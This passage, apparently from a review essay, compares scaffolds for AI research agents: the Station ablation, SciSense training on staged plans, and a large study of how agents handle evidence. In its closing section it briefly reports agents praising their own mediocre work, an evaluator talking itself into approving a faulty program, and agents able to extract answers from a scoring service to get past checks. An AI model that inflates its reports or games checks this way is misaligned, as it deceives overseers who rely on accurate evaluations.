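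The ablation is better evidence of what the Supervisor and the reviews contribute. On the first task, removing both lowered the share of findings that Station recovered from 75.8% to 57.9%. The drop was especially large for findings that required an agent to use an earlier discovery, for example by altering an internal plan and watching the network's behaviour change. Without the Supervisor and reviews, agents tended to keep finding new internal signals rather than asking what the signals did.

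But even the reduced version recovered three times as much as AI Scientist-v2, which averaged 19.2% with its best model, so about two thirds of Station's lead did not come from the Supervisor or the reviews. The test also covered only one task, with three runs of each version, and Chung co-wrote the paper that the task is based on. Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and the reviews together, so the lost findings could be due to either.

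I'm cautious about crediting the commitment rule in particular. Agents stayed with a direction for 67.0 ticks on average with the rule and 55.5 without it, so they didn't switch very often even without it. Station had also found nearly everything it would find by tick 100, when no agent could have completed more than one 60-tick commitment. Persistence may matter more for harder findings, most of which Station missed even with all 300 ticks.

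Some individual cases suggest that the reviews help. One agent had built a method for analysing how the game-playing network tracks walls and corridors, which never move and so reveal little about planning. After a review, it applied the same method to the boxes the network pushes. In 71.7% of 92 reviews, the agent's next experiments deepened or checked its existing work, but Du and Chung don't report how often agents did this without a review.

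A commitment can also keep an agent working on a poor question. An author of the paper about internal plans rated 24 of the agents' proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for dwelling on minor details. The Supervisor is instructed to approve most initial proposals and then enforce them for 60 ticks. A rule that made approval harder and switching easier might do better, at least if the agent judging the proposals had good taste.

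### Training a model on staged plans

A developer can also train a model to plan in stages. *Structure Liberates* describes SciSense, a project that trained eight open models to write research plans based on the eight-stage account of sensemaking. A much larger model wrote 120,000 example plans of two kinds. For a "hindsight" plan, it was given a real paper and some of the works it cites, and reconstructed a plan leading from those works to the paper. For a "foresight" plan, it was given only the cited works and proposed a new direction. The smaller models then learned to write such plans from the cited works alone.

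The paper's main finding is that training on hindsight plans, which lead to a known result, worked better than training on foresight plans, which don't. With a 32-billion-parameter model, training on hindsight plans produced plans that scored 2.0% higher for quality and were more varied. However, both kinds of training data follow the sensemaking framework, so this comparison can't show whether stages help.

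A comparison with the same model before training addresses the question more directly. The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model. A language model rated quality from 1 to 5, and the other columns compare five plans that the 32-billion-parameter model wrote from the same papers.

| Training | Quality | Shared wording (lower is more varied) | Similarity of meaning (lower is more varied) | Distance by BERTScore (higher is more varied) | Distance by Sentence Mover's (higher is more varied) |
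|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | 0.244 | 0.932 | 0.348 | 0.245 |
| Foresight | 2.48 | 0.292 | 0.872 | 0.342 | 0.232 |
| Hindsight | 2.53 | 0.156 | 0.778 | 0.391 | 0.303 |

Training on either kind of plan slightly improved quality, as it did for the other seven models. Hindsight training also made the plans more varied on all four measures. Foresight training made them less varied on three of the four, even though its examples were staged too, so staging doesn't reliably increase variety. The increase from hindsight training may come from its use of real papers. The paper's explanation is that each hindsight example leads to a different real paper, while one model generated all the foresight examples.

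The small gains in quality may not come from the stages either. The models were trained on at least 50,000 plans written by a much larger model, and they might have improved as much if those plans had no stages. Nobody tested this by training a model on unstaged plans from the same larger model.

It is also unclear how closely the examples followed the eight stages. The prompt for foresight plans specifies a hypothesised breakthrough followed by a five-part research programme, from idea formulation to analysis. Hindsight plans follow an outline supplied for each paper. When a model later labelled passages by stage, the stages appeared in both kinds of plan, but in different proportions and not in a strict order. One foresight plan opens with its hypothesis and gathers evidence afterwards. SciSense is therefore better evidence for using detailed plans than for using a fixed sequence.

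In the project's small test with a coding agent, plans from every trained version also led to better code and papers than a planning prompt written by a person. This is some evidence for planning in detail before coding.

### How much can a scaffold change?

The choice of scaffold may hardly matter. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas of science. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, had a known procedure. Others, such as identifying the metal ions in an unknown solution before the sample ran out, required the agent to form and test hypotheses. The runs used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each in two scaffolds.

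To separate a model's ability from its scaffold, the researchers first gave each model a written test of the knowledge and reasoning that each area requires. They estimated ability with a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If *a* is 1 and ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

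They then used these abilities to predict success on the real tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, the task and its breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

This is strong evidence that a better model helps more than switching between the study's two scaffolds, but those scaffolds were very similar. One was ReAct, in which the model writes its thoughts and tool instructions as a single text. The other differed only in having the model issue its instructions in a structured format. Some tasks did come in a fixed series of subtasks, such as working out a molecule's formula before its structure, but agents in both scaffolds went through the same series, so the study never compared working in stages with working without them.

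The share of variance explained by the choice of scaffold also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers compare. Suppose three models succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time on average, and two scaffolds succeed 47% and 53% of the time. If the effects add up, the choice of scaffold accounts for 1.5% of the variance in average success rates. Adding a third scaffold that succeeds 70% of the time raises that share to about 14%.

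The findings about evidence are more worrying for staged assistants. In 68% of the runs examined, the agent obtained a result and then carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. The agent ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7% of runs. It revised a belief because a result had refuted it in 26% of runs, but some of the other runs may not have produced any contrary results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs, and on a sample of 25 its labels agreed with human experts' 95.7% of the time.

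If a model ignores contrary results when it works freely, it may well ignore them in an analysis stage too. The stage can require a verdict on the hypothesis, but the same model writes the verdict. A gate that makes the agent list every result and explain what each one implies might help. Ríos-García and colleagues tested two scaffolds, neither with a gate like this, so their evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that better scaffolds alone can't fix the problem.

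One other experiment of theirs supports this. Before some runs, they gave the agent the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including the tool results. On several tasks with a known procedure, one or two good steps improved the agent's chances of success. On tasks that required testing hypotheses, and on planning how to synthesise a molecule, it did better only if it received nearly the whole successful run. A good reading stage and a sensible plan might likewise do little for an assistant that can't interpret its results. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle evidence better.

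### Which aids do strong models still need?

Fixed stages may be useful only temporarily, because developers add them to make up for things a model can't do. Anthropic warns that assumptions about these limits go out of date as models improve. The sprints and context resets fit this pattern, as do the parts that Liu's team removed from its mathematics agent. Keeping a fixed sequence after a model no longer needs it may also do harm, as the workflow that rushed Opus 4.6 into full training runs apparently did.

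Strong models still benefited from other kinds of structure, none of which required a fixed order of steps. Opus 4.6 built more with a planner and missed faults that an evaluator caught. Nine agents running on the same model did better when given different starting directions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were among the agents that recovered more findings with a Supervisor and regular reviews.

Some of these aids may stay useful as models improve because they don't make up for a lack of ability. A one-line request for a music program doesn't specify how many features the user wants, and a more capable model can't find that out from the same line, so a planner or a short conversation with the user has to set the scope. Starting directions may stay useful for a similar reason. Nine copies of one model tend to choose the same idea, and nine copies of a better model may also all choose the same one,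 even if it is a better idea.

The case for fixed stages is strongest for outside checks. The engineer who built the coding scaffold found that agents praised their own mediocre work. Even a separate evaluator at first noticed real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the program. It became reliable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions. With Opus 4.6, checking wasted money on tasks the model could already do well but was still worthwhile at the edge of its ability. People will presumably keep giving better models harder tasks, so there will still be work at that edge. Greater ability can also make checking more necessary, because an agent clever enough to extract the answers from a scoring service will get past checks that would have stopped a weaker one.

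The evidence for commitment is weaker because it rests mainly on the Station ablation, which can't separate the effects of the 60-tick rule from those of the reviews. Commitment does address a real problem, since an agent without a score can't easily tell a hard question from a hopeless one. But a model with better judgment might learn when to persist, and a rule forcing it to persist would then mostly hinder it.

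Better storage could even make stages more useful by reducing the information lost in handoffs. Anthropic now keeps the complete record of a session outside the context window, where the model can go back to any part of it. Wen and colleagues found that their agents did best when every shared finding was copied into their own workspace, where they could browse and find results they wouldn't have known to search for. An analysis stage with access to the full record could recover a concern that the reading stage left out of its notes, if something prompted it to look.
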